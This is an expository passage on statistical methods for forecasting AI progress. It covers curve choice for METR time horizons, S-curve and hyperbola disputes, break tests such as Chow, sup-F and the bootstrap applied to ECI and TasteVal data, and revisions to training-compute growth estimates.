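Two of the six methods predicted a score directly from an AI model's training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either Elo or PC-1, and then converted it to a score. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark results that captures the most variation between models.

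The data covered 38 language models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues split the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives the average RMSE for frontier models, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
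|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method missed by about eight percentage points. Release date did better than compute in both two-step methods. In a separate test on all models, however, it was the worst single predictor of scores, with an error of 0.146 compared with 0.102 for compute. This is probably because developers release weak models all the time, so release date is much more useful for predicting the best model's score than a typical model's. The frontier errors come from very few models, and Pimpale and colleagues caution that they are noisy.

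For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, the second-best route, because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating. They predicted that by January 2026 language models would solve 54% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with a simple set of tools, and 87% with the best available set-up. These forecasts differ by 33 points, while switching from Elo to PC-1 had changed the backtest error by only about one, so the definition of what to forecast mattered far more than the choice between Elo and PC-1. They also warned that they had ignored the recent growth of computation at run time, which might make their forecasts too low.

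### When the data cannot separate the curves

Epoch fitted its curves to METR's published time horizons as if each were exact. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, instead starts from the results on individual tasks and estimates task difficulty, model ability and the trend together. In the model, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes people, plus a random amount, because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others. The trend in ability can be a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a saturating S-curve.

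All four curves fit about equally well, with ELPD-LOO scores that differed by at most about six points. ELPD-LOO sums the log probabilities that a curve assigns to each result when fitted to all the others. It is a less demanding test for choosing a trend than a backtest, because leaving out one result still leaves the same AI model's results on other tasks. It therefore mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps in the data, not how well it predicts results after the data ends.

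The forecasts differ much more than the fits. For each trend, the table shows the mean date of reaching each of two 50% time horizons, with a 95% credible interval that contains the date with 95% probability if the model is right.

| Trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
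| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The saturating trend almost never reaches either threshold. The linear and quadratic trends differ by ten months on the nearer threshold and 31 months on the farther one. Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings, which is almost four years on the linear trend, with its doubling time of 4.3 months, and about two years on the quadratic trend.

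Each interval assumes that its curve is right, so none of them includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. For example, the linear interval for the 125-year horizon runs from mid-2031 to late 2033, which excludes the mean dates in both other rows. One remedy is to give weight to several curves, but these fits are so close that the weights come mostly from the forecaster's prior. The intervals are also too narrow because the reanalysis treats the human task times as exact, a limitation it acknowledges.

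#### The argument over 80% horizons

According to the same reanalysis, METR overstates horizons at 80% success by about a factor of ten. This claim depends on whether "80% success" refers to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen task of that length. The second standard is harder to meet because, at high success rates, unusually difficult tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives a horizon of 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second, while METR reported about 15.

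Researchers connected with METR agreed in reply that the second definition is the useful one, but said that METR's method already comes close to it. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones. A statistician who works with METR had also built a separate Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. The statistician tentatively suggested that the results differ because the reanalysis includes tasks whose lengths researchers only estimated. Errors in those estimates look like extra variation in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks have actual human timings.

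The dispute affects the level of the horizon more than its growth, but the level still changes the forecast dates. A 26-fold difference in the horizon, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 4.7 doublings, or about 20 months on the linear trend. The reanalysis's own linear forecast shifts by the same amount, with the one-month horizon at 80% success moving from February 2029 to October 2030. Under the quadratic trend, the delay is 11 months. The limit of about a year given in the reanalysis's summary is therefore right for the quadratic trend but not for the linear one.

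#### The scale of the horizontal and vertical axes

The reanalysis assumed that task difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption with results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible rising curve, fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families and scored its predictions on the rest. They repeated this until every family had been used for testing. Their two versions of the curve beat the straight line on all 12 of their scores.

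The fitted curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so in that range longer tasks are barely harder for AI. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two rises look the same on a log scale. This could make a trend appear to bend even if ability grows steadily. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. Their estimates of underlying ability, once rescaled, nearly match METR's horizons.

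These tests could distinguish the two curves because 26 AI models and 228 tasks give nearly 6,000 model-task pairs. The trend over time has only 26 release dates, and fewer if the forecaster keeps only the models that set records.

Joining two versions of a benchmark can also create a bend. The reanalysis avoided this in its main results by using only METR's newer task suite, and combined the old and new suites in an appendix. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven models that METR had measured on both suites. One doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If an analyst combines old and new values in one series without converting them, steady progress could appear to speed up by about a fifth at the join.

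### The dispute over S-curves

Exponential growth cannot continue forever, so many people expect time horizons to follow an S-curve, also called a sigmoid. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then levels off toward a ceiling. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, which on the standard logistic S-curve comes at half the ceiling.

METR considered this shape in its original study and kept the exponential. The study had only 12 frontier models, and a two-parameter exponential already explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. METR argued that more parameters would probably fit the noise. It added that the early part of a logistic curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so nobody can estimate when a plateau will come without signs of levelling off.

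A logistic curve that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling lies below the matching exponential by that same fraction. The shortfall is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50%, or a factor of two, at the inflection point, which is halfway to the ceiling. METR has said the error bars on a single horizon are usually about a factor of two in each direction. One new measurement would therefore be unlikely to reveal a slowdown before the series was halfway to its ceiling.

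#### A forecast of an early plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged METR's choice in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a three-parameter logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found the inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so the fit implied that horizons would never reach twice their level on that date.

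They also proposed a mechanism. In their second model, a base component and a reasoning component multiply each other:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each component follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term applies only to models with reasoning training. In this fit, base capabilities reach their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning capabilities in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. On this view, past growth looked exponential because new technologies kept arriving as the gains from older ones ran out, and growth will stop unless another breakthrough of the same size follows.

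Ge and colleagues prove a theorem for a simpler version of their model, in which overall capability is a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. On a log scale, each S-curve adds to the growth rate until it levels off, so the total growth rate falls in stages to zero. Because this growth rate can never rise, the simpler version fits poorly with a series that steepened after 2024. The model they fitted to the data can speed up because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

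The statistical case for the S-curve was based on the size of its errors. The table gives the average squared error in the horizon for each fit.

| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

This comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. All the errors are in-sample, and their models have more parameters than METR's. The single S-curve minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, which is the quantity in the table, while METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm. Missing a 200-minute horizon by 10% adds 400 to the sum of squares in minutes, while missing a two-minute horizon by 100% adds only four. A curve that closely fits the last few AI models will therefore score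 best, however badly it fits the earlier ones.

Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not validated the assumption that the components multiply, and that they model only two components of progress. They call a plateau a plausible alternative and say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference keeps that disclaimer in its abstract but has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

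#### What later models did

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. Its data ended in November 2025 and left out Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model. METR's corrected figures rose by a factor of 2.5 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than the total growth the curve allowed after June 2025. The intervals are wide, but even the lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is well above METR's central estimate for every model in the fit.

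The two-component model is harder to judge because its forecast doesn't diverge from the exponential until mid-2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported one-week horizon counts against a plateau, but that estimate depends on METR's new tasks.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, lists the February forecast among other plateaus that forecasters predicted too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasters repeatedly projected the same for growing solar installations, but both trends continued. The essay accepts that every exponential ends, but objects to assuming that the end comes at the time of the analysis. Its list cannot show how often plateau forecasts are wrong, because it leaves out the correct ones.

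For a trend whose causes nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, which says that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for T years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

x / (T + x)

Counting from 2019 gives T = 7 and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years, but this depends on what counts as the same trend. The essay's own rule counts from the last change of shape. If reasoning models changed the trend in September 2024, T was only about 1.7 years and the chance rises to 54%. Lindy's law doesn't predict the direction of the next change, which could be another acceleration, so it favors neither the exponential nor the S-curve.

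### The hyperbola

A hyperbola makes the opposite prediction from an S-curve. It has the form

H = A / (t₁ − t)^q

so the horizon H becomes infinite on the date t₁. Growth of this kind would follow if AI progress fed back into itself strongly enough. After METR added GPT-5 to its series in August 2025, an analyst reported that hyperbolas fitted the horizons much better than an exponential did. The estimated date of infinity was November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3.

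A second analyst found that the first had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then scored both by squared errors in the horizons. The same mismatch favoured the S-curve a few months later. With q = 2, the hyperbola's total error was 0.21 and the exponential's was 1.29. When the second analyst fitted the exponential directly to the horizons, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The hyperbola also did worse on a log scale. The first analyst accepted the correction. The first two dates have since passed without horizons becoming infinite.

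The correction removed the evidence for these particular hyperbolas, but it did not rule out growth faster than exponential. The second analyst also tried a double exponential, which was almost indistinguishable from the exponential over the past data but grew much faster afterwards. One trend in the Bayesian reanalysis reached an infinite horizon at some future date, and the posterior distribution for that date was almost identical to the prior.

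## Testing past data for a change of trend

Splitting a series in two and fitting a line to each part almost always improves the fit, even if the trend didn't change. A break test checks whether the improvement is larger than noise alone would usually produce. The threshold depends on whether the forecaster chose the possible break date beforehand or searched the data for it.

### A date fixed in advance

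The Chow test is for a date chosen beforehand. It compares the residual sum of squares from one line through all n points (RSS₁) with the combined sum from separate lines before and after the date (RSS₂):

F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂)/q) / (RSS₂/(n − 2q))

Here q is the number of parameters that may change, which is two for a line (its level and its slope). The numerator is the improvement per extra parameter, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. Without a break, F is usually near 1. The p-value is the probability of an F at least as large as the observed one if there is no break. For two lines with independent, normal errors of constant size, it is

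p = (1 + 2F/ν)^(−ν/2), where ν = n − 4

As an example, 18 models set a new ECI record between March 2023 and June 2026, by the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, which makes that a natural date to test. One line through the 18 scores leaves an RSS of 166.7 and two lines leave 19.3, so

F = (147.4/2) / (19.3/14) = 53.5

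The p-value is below one in a million. The slope rises from 2.3 to 14.2 points a year, and the level jumps by about eight points.

A break date is fixed in advance only if the reason for choosing it comes from outside the series. Someone who sees a bend in a chart and then tests at the bend has already searched for the date by eye. The choice of date can matter a lot when the suspected break is recent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) uses an internal version of the ECI, on which Mythos Preview scored well above the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports ratios of up to 4.3 for other break dates. All these ratios depend heavily on one model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, scored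 only about one point above the old trend line, but it is a weaker model than Mythos, so its score is little evidence about the frontier.

### Searching for the date

If the date is unknown, the forecaster can calculate F for every possible date and take the largest value, called sup-F, as Richard Quandt proposed. The search leaves out dates near either end, where one of the lines would have too few points. The table shows part of the search for the 18 ECI records, with at least three models on each side of each date.

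| First model after the break | Slope before, points a year | Slope after, points a year | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.9 | 15.6 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.6 | 15.1 | 35 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 54 |
| o1, December 2024 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 4 |

The largest F needs a higher critical value, the threshold above which the forecaster reports a break, than the F for a single fixed date. With 18 points and no break, F at a single fixed date exceeds 3.7 only 5% of the time. The search covers 13 dates, and if their results were independent, at least one would exceed 3.7 in 49% of series with no break. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% however much the results overlap, because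 the probability of a false alarm at each date is then less than 0.05/13. Donald Andrews calculated less conservative critical values, but they are for long series.

The ECI result exceeds all of these thresholds, but it depends on GPT-4, the only record-setter before February 2024. Without GPT-4, the largest F falls from 54 to 7.1. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the result, since GPT-4 would have to score about 112 to lie on the later trend, and its 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. The data support a slow period after GPT-4's release, but a single early score is weak evidence of when that period ended.

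### A bootstrap for short series

With a dozen or so points, the forecaster can find the p-value by simulation:

1. Fit one line to the real series and record the residuals.
2. Create an artificial series by adding randomly drawn residuals to that line. This series has realistic noise but no break.
3. Search the artificial series for its largest F, using the same rules as for the real one.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

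This bootstrap accounts for the search by repeating it on every artificial series. It doesn't require normal errors, but drawing residuals at random assumes that the noise is equally large throughout and that neighbouring errors are unrelated. If several models in a row tend to lie above the line, the p-value will be too low.

Correlated errors can have a large effect on a test for a change of trend. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) tests whether global warming has sped up. After allowing for correlation between monthly temperatures, an estimate had to be about 2.5 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of the usual 1.96. The paper's bootstrap preserves the correlation by flipping the signs of residuals in blocks of ten months, but a series of 17 AI models is too short to divide into useful blocks.

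### More than one break

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) describes a version that requires each segment to contain at least 15% of the data. For each number of breaks, this version finds the dates that minimise the total RSS. It stops adding breaks when another would not significantly improve the fit.

Trying every combination of dates would be slow for a long series, so the method uses dynamic programming. It first calculates the RSS of a line fitted to each allowed segment. If the first j points are divided into three segments in the best way, the points before the last segment must also be divided into two in the best way. The computer can therefore build each solution from shorter ones it has already stored.

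The version of the test in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* finds too many breaks because it uses ordinary F critical values, which don't account for the search for break dates. Short series also provide few data points per parameter. Fitting three separate lines with two unknown break dates requires eight parameters, and Epoch's series of reasoning models has 13 points.

On the ECI, we can test for a second break only after September 2024, because the five earlier records are too few to split. Among the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the largest F is 3.8, for a break in October 2025. That would give p = 0.06 even if the date had been fixed in advance, so these data do not support a second break. The data end in June 2026, before the recent scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

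### TasteVal: one break in two measures

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) carries out the whole procedure on an AI series. Its benchmark measures how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. The model proposes experiments, and a coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts serves as the baseline.

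The benchmark gives two measures. The compute multiplier compares how much computing time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares their final scores and ignores the time taken.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to the logarithms of both measures for 17 models that were at the frontier when released. They looked for a change of trend at every release date with at least three models on each side, and calculated the p-value by running the same search on 3,000 artificial series.

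| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date of largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Bootstrap p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Trend adopted | Two lines | One line |
| Doubling time (95% interval) | 14.0 months before (6.6 to 54), 3.0 months after (1.7 to 5.0) | 14.6 months throughout (8.4 to 29.8) |

The performance multiplier shows how much searching for the date matters. If the date had been fixed in advance, an F of 7.2 with 17 points would give p = 0.008, which most analysts would call strong evidence. Searching over 12 possible dates could raise p to at most 0.09 if the errors were normal. The bootstrap p-value is higher still, probably because the residuals are not normal.

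Jaffe and Sherburn therefore keep a single line for the performance multiplier. That is a sensible default, but p = 0.12 does not show that the trend was constant, since a moderate change can easily go undetected in 17 noisy points. The shared date does not confirm a break in the performance multiplier either, because both measures come from the same runs and share much of their noise. The two measures could also really differ, if recent models reach a good result much sooner but end up only somewhat better.

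The date of the break in the compute multiplier is less certain than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times, the break fell on 11 December in 48% of cases and at a nearby release in most of the others. They chose the date again in each resample, so the interval for the new doubling time includes this uncertainty. Fixing the date would have narrowed the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months. Without the two newest models, 82% of resamples still showed a significant break.

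Calculating the multiplier involves comparing older and newer models against different references, which could also have created a break in the trend. But the references change around December 2024 and June 2026, not December 2025, and the break also appears in a direct comparison of every model with the experts.

The choice between fitting one trend line and two greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this result a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

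### How firm is the 2024 break?

There is strong evidence that AI progress sped up, but weak evidence for when. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extended the ECI back to December 2021 and fitted two lines to 17 record-setting models, requiring the lines to meet at the break. After trying 5,000 dates, Epoch chose 8 April 2024 as the break, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024.

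BIC favours the break by 3.4 points, which Epoch AI converts to odds of 5.7 to one. A forecaster who started at four to one against a break would end at only 1.4 to one in favour. Epoch's published scores imply an F statistic of about 10 for the change of slope, which gives p = 0.007 if the break date was fixed in advance. Allowing for the search for a break date would raise the p-value.

Epoch also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, and BIC favoured the break in about 80% of the samples. This measures how much the result depends on particular models, but not how often noise alone would produce such a result, because the resampled data still contain any bend in the real data. Estimating that frequency would require artificial series with no break, as in Jaffe and Sherburn.

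The old pace of 8.3 points a year is a rough average. In Epoch's extended data, the record rose by almost 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, by seven over the following year and by less than one the year after. The scores before 2023 also have wide intervals, such as 82 to 110 for DeepMind's Gopher, the earliest record-setter.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method behind the ECI, also found a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their scale, a factor of 1.95. This is just short of the factor of two they required before reporting an acceleration, and that rule often gave false alarms in their simulations. The two studies use much the same benchmark data, so their agreement on the date adds little evidence.

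METR's time horizons come from separate tasks and are more independent. An analyst fitted two lines to METR's record-setting models and repeated the fit thousands of times, randomly removing 20% of the points each time. BIC usually favoured including a break in the trend. The 5th to 95th percentile of the break dates ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024, although half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024. Epoch AI, also using METR's data, dated the break to October 2024 and estimated that the growth rate increased by 40%.

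#### Why the date can come out too early

Requiring the lines to meet can shift the estimated date. If scores jump when a new kind of model arrives, joined lines can reach the higher level only by starting to climb earlier. The 18 ECI records show this effect: lines free to jump fit best with a break in September 2024, while joined lines fit best with a bend no later than February 2024. The April date is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up before the first reasoning models.

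### When the trend only curves

A smoothly accelerating trend can also produce a significant break. Vera-Valdés proves that if a trend keeps growing faster than a straight line, a break test will eventually reject a single straight line and report a break date. Nothing need have happened on that date, because the test shows only that the rate of growth was not constant.

Testing for a break between two straight lines gives a false date when the trend is quadratic. If y = ct², a straight line fitted over L years leaves an average squared residual of c²L⁴/180, so halving the length cuts it to a sixteenth. For 18 evenly spaced points without noise, fitting two lines instead of one gives an F of about 110. The total RSS is smallest when both lines cover the same length of time, so the test puts the break exactly halfway through the series. Adding three years of earlier data would move the supposed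 break back by a year and a half.

A forecaster can check whether a break is real by starting the series at different dates and searching for the break again. The date of a real break should stay about the same, apart from noise, while a date that moves with the middle of the data suggests a curve. Another check is to fit a curve directly. On the 18 ECI records, a quadratic has an RSS of 89, compared with 31 for two joined lines and 19 for two separate lines. Both line models have clearly better BICs despite their extra parameters. The ECI's bend is therefore too sharp for a quadratic, though another smooth curve might fit better.

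The TasteVal trend could be a smooth curve rather than two straight lines. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the compute multiplier is above the single line at both ends of the series and below it in the middle. A smooth upward curve would leave the same pattern, but their search compares two lines with one and does not test a curve. Epoch AI acknowledges in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a web summary of the paper by Ho and colleagues, that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

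To test whether growth is speeding up, Vera-Valdés recommends testing directly for curvature, using several curves. A significant result does not show which curve is right. All three of his curves indicated that warming had accelerated, but they gave different forecasts for 2050.

### Explanations for the 2024 change

Even an exact date for the acceleration would not identify its cause, since several things changed in AI during 2024. The most common explanation is reasoning models and the reinforcement learning used to train them, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with both. Reasoning models have also improved faster than other models since then.

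However, progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too. Their highest ECI score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Reasoning models therefore cannot explain the whole change. One suggested explanation is that developers were already using reinforcement learning before they released reasoning models, for instance to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programming.

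*Straight lines on graphs*, an essay by a colleague of METR's Thomas Kwa, doubts that reinforcement learning is the main cause of the kink in METR's trend. It suggests three other explanations:

- **Narrower progress.** Companies train models on tasks that a computer can check automatically, and evaluators prefer such tasks for the same reason. The measured gains would then be real but would overstate progress on a more representative set of tasks.
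- **Tasks that suit AI.** Some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite let a model check its score repeatedly, which may favour AI over people.
- **Chance.** With about 20 effective data points, a kink can be hard to distinguish from noise around an unchanged trend. The essay accepts that this becomes less plausible as more data arrive.

The kink in the measuring scale that Lewis suspects is another possible explanation.

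These explanations lead to different forecasts. If progress has become narrower, the faster trend may continue on benchmarks while progress on other work is slower. If reasoning training caused the change, future growth depends on how long its gains last, and Ge and colleagues expect them to run out. The break tests cannot show whether they will, because they use only data from before any such slowdown.

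## Training compute and prices as worked cases

Training compute has a much longer record than AI capability, and analysts have already revised its trend several times. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reviews the early estimates. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez fitted a line to 15 systems in *AI and Compute*, a post on OpenAI's blog. They found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 11-fold a year. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled soon after the post appeared. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. At the pace estimated in 2018, it would have used almost 600 times as much.

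Sevilla and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by collecting 123 systems and dividing them into three groups.

| Group | Models in the fit | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17 to 29) |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) |
| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17) |

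The first large-scale models used about a hundred times as much training compute as ordinary models of the time. A single line that starts among the ordinary models and ends among the large-scale ones is therefore steeper than the trend within either group. Comparing two large-scale models, such as AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, leaves out that jump.

The division into eras also has weaknesses. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. They also say that the group's slower growth may be noise. When they looked only at record-setting models, they found equally fast growth before and after September 2015. The start date of the deep learning era matters much less, since moving it from 2010 to 2012 changes the doubling time for all models from 5.6 months to 5.7.

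### The same curves on two samples

By May 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, enough for a more formal comparison. It fitted a simple exponential, an exponential with one break where the growth rate changes, an exponential that can also jump at the break, and a hyperbola. Every break had to leave at least ten models on each side. Epoch scored the curves by BIC and by ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits each curve to nine-tenths of the models and measures its error on the rest. It then repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled versions of the data.

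Epoch ran this procedure on all the notable models and again on those that were among the ten largest when they were released. The published BIC values imply that the second sample had about 90 models.

| | All notable models | Ten largest on release |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated error, simple exponential | 3.27 | 0.74 |
| Cross-validated error, change of slope | 3.27 | 0.63 |
| Change in BIC from allowing a change of slope | +6 | −38 |
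| Resamples in which the change of slope won | 42% | 100% |
| Yearly growth after the break (90% interval) | 5.6-fold (3.9 to over 100,000) | 3.3-fold (2.8 to 4.1) |

The errors are mean squared errors on a log scale. The width of the published growth intervals implies that the logarithms are base ten. If so, a typical notable model is a factor of 64 away from the trend line, and a typical top-ten model is a factor of 7 away. The upper limit of 100,000 is absurdly high because some resamples put the break as late as October 2023. The line fitted after the break then covers only a few months and follows the noise in about ten models.

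Noise can only partly explain why a slowdown appears among the top ten models but not in the larger sample. The larger sample has almost four times as many models, which makes up for much of its extra scatter. Its 90% interval for growth over the whole period runs from 3.7-fold to 4.6-fold a year, and the interval for the top ten runs from 4.9-fold to 5.7-fold. The ratio of upper to lower limit is 1.24 for the larger sample and 1.16 for the top ten, so the two growth estimates are almost equally precise. Growth also changes in opposite directions at the fitted breaks, speeding up slightly among notable models and slowing down among the largest.

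The samples therefore differ in content as well as noise. The notable models include many small specialised systems, so their trend depends partly on which kinds of model researchers published. For the largest models, Epoch suggests, without confidence, that developers before 2018 were using only a small part of the available hardware and could scale up quickly, but that training runs above about 10²² FLOP then required large dedicated clusters.

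The choice of which models to include can also create a trend. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about twice as fast as for notable models in general. But growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. Anyone who extended the faster trend would have assumed that the catch-up was continuing after it had ended.

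### Two AlphaGo systems and one company

The result for the largest models depends heavily on whether the fit includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017. Epoch AI treated them as outliers because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, and it fitted the curves with and without them.

| | With both systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Recent yearly growth, change of slope | 3.3-fold | 4.2-fold |
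| Recent yearly growth, change of slope and jump | 4.4-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Cross-validated error, simple exponential | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Cross-validated error, change of slope | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Cross-validated error, change of slope and jump | 0.60 | 0.54 |

In the change-of-slope model, leaving out the two AlphaGo systems raises recent growth from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year, which doubles a forecast three years ahead. It also removes most of the evidence that a break improves predictions. Allowing a change of slope then cuts the cross-validated error by 4%, compared with 15% when the systems are included, and the version with a jump does slightly worse than the simple exponential. The change-of-slope model still has the better BIC, by 21 points, and still wins in every resample. The number of models in the top group matters far less, with overall growth staying between 5.1-fold and 5.5-fold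 a year for any cut-off from the five largest to the twenty largest.

The compute estimates have since changed. Lyzhov's comparison implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's 2025 table lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, roughly 300 times less. The lower figure may leave out the simulated games. On the new figures, neither AlphaGo system stands out, and the model with the most training compute up to the end of 2017 is Google's translation system GNMT. GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute as GNMT, so the stall that Lyzhov reported largely disappears. A break test could not have revealed this, because it takes the recorded values as given.

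Fits to a single company's models are even less stable. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it was unclear whether the company had started to scale up faster. Epoch AI compared the candidate fits on the company's largest models.

| Curve | BIC relative to the simple exponential | Cross-validated error | Recent yearly growth (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 0 | 1.37 | 4.9-fold (3.8 to 6.1) |
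| Change of slope | −26 | 1.42 | 3.5-fold (2.5 to 9.7) |
| Change of slope and jump | −34 | 1.50 | 5.2-fold (4.2 to 14) |

BIC strongly favours a break, while cross-validation favours the simple exponential. Some fits with a break show growth speeding up, while others show it slowing down. Epoch kept the simple exponential, which is reasonable when the extra parameters improve the fit but not the predictions. The estimate for OpenAI's flagship GPT models is even noisier. It is based on only five models and puts growth at 10.9-fold a year, with an interval from 4 to 63.

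### The growth rate since 2024

In May 2024, Epoch AI's overall advice was to expect training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year. It checked this rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, and the results roughly matched later models. But the rate had been estimated partly from the models it was meant to predict. Using data only up to June 2020, Epoch found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest. Projecting from GPT-3 at those rates gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 28 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the date of Gemini Ultra's release. Epoch estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the forecast from the largest models would have been more than five times too high. By 2020, the slowdown that Epoch later dated to 2018 had barely affected the simple exponential fit.

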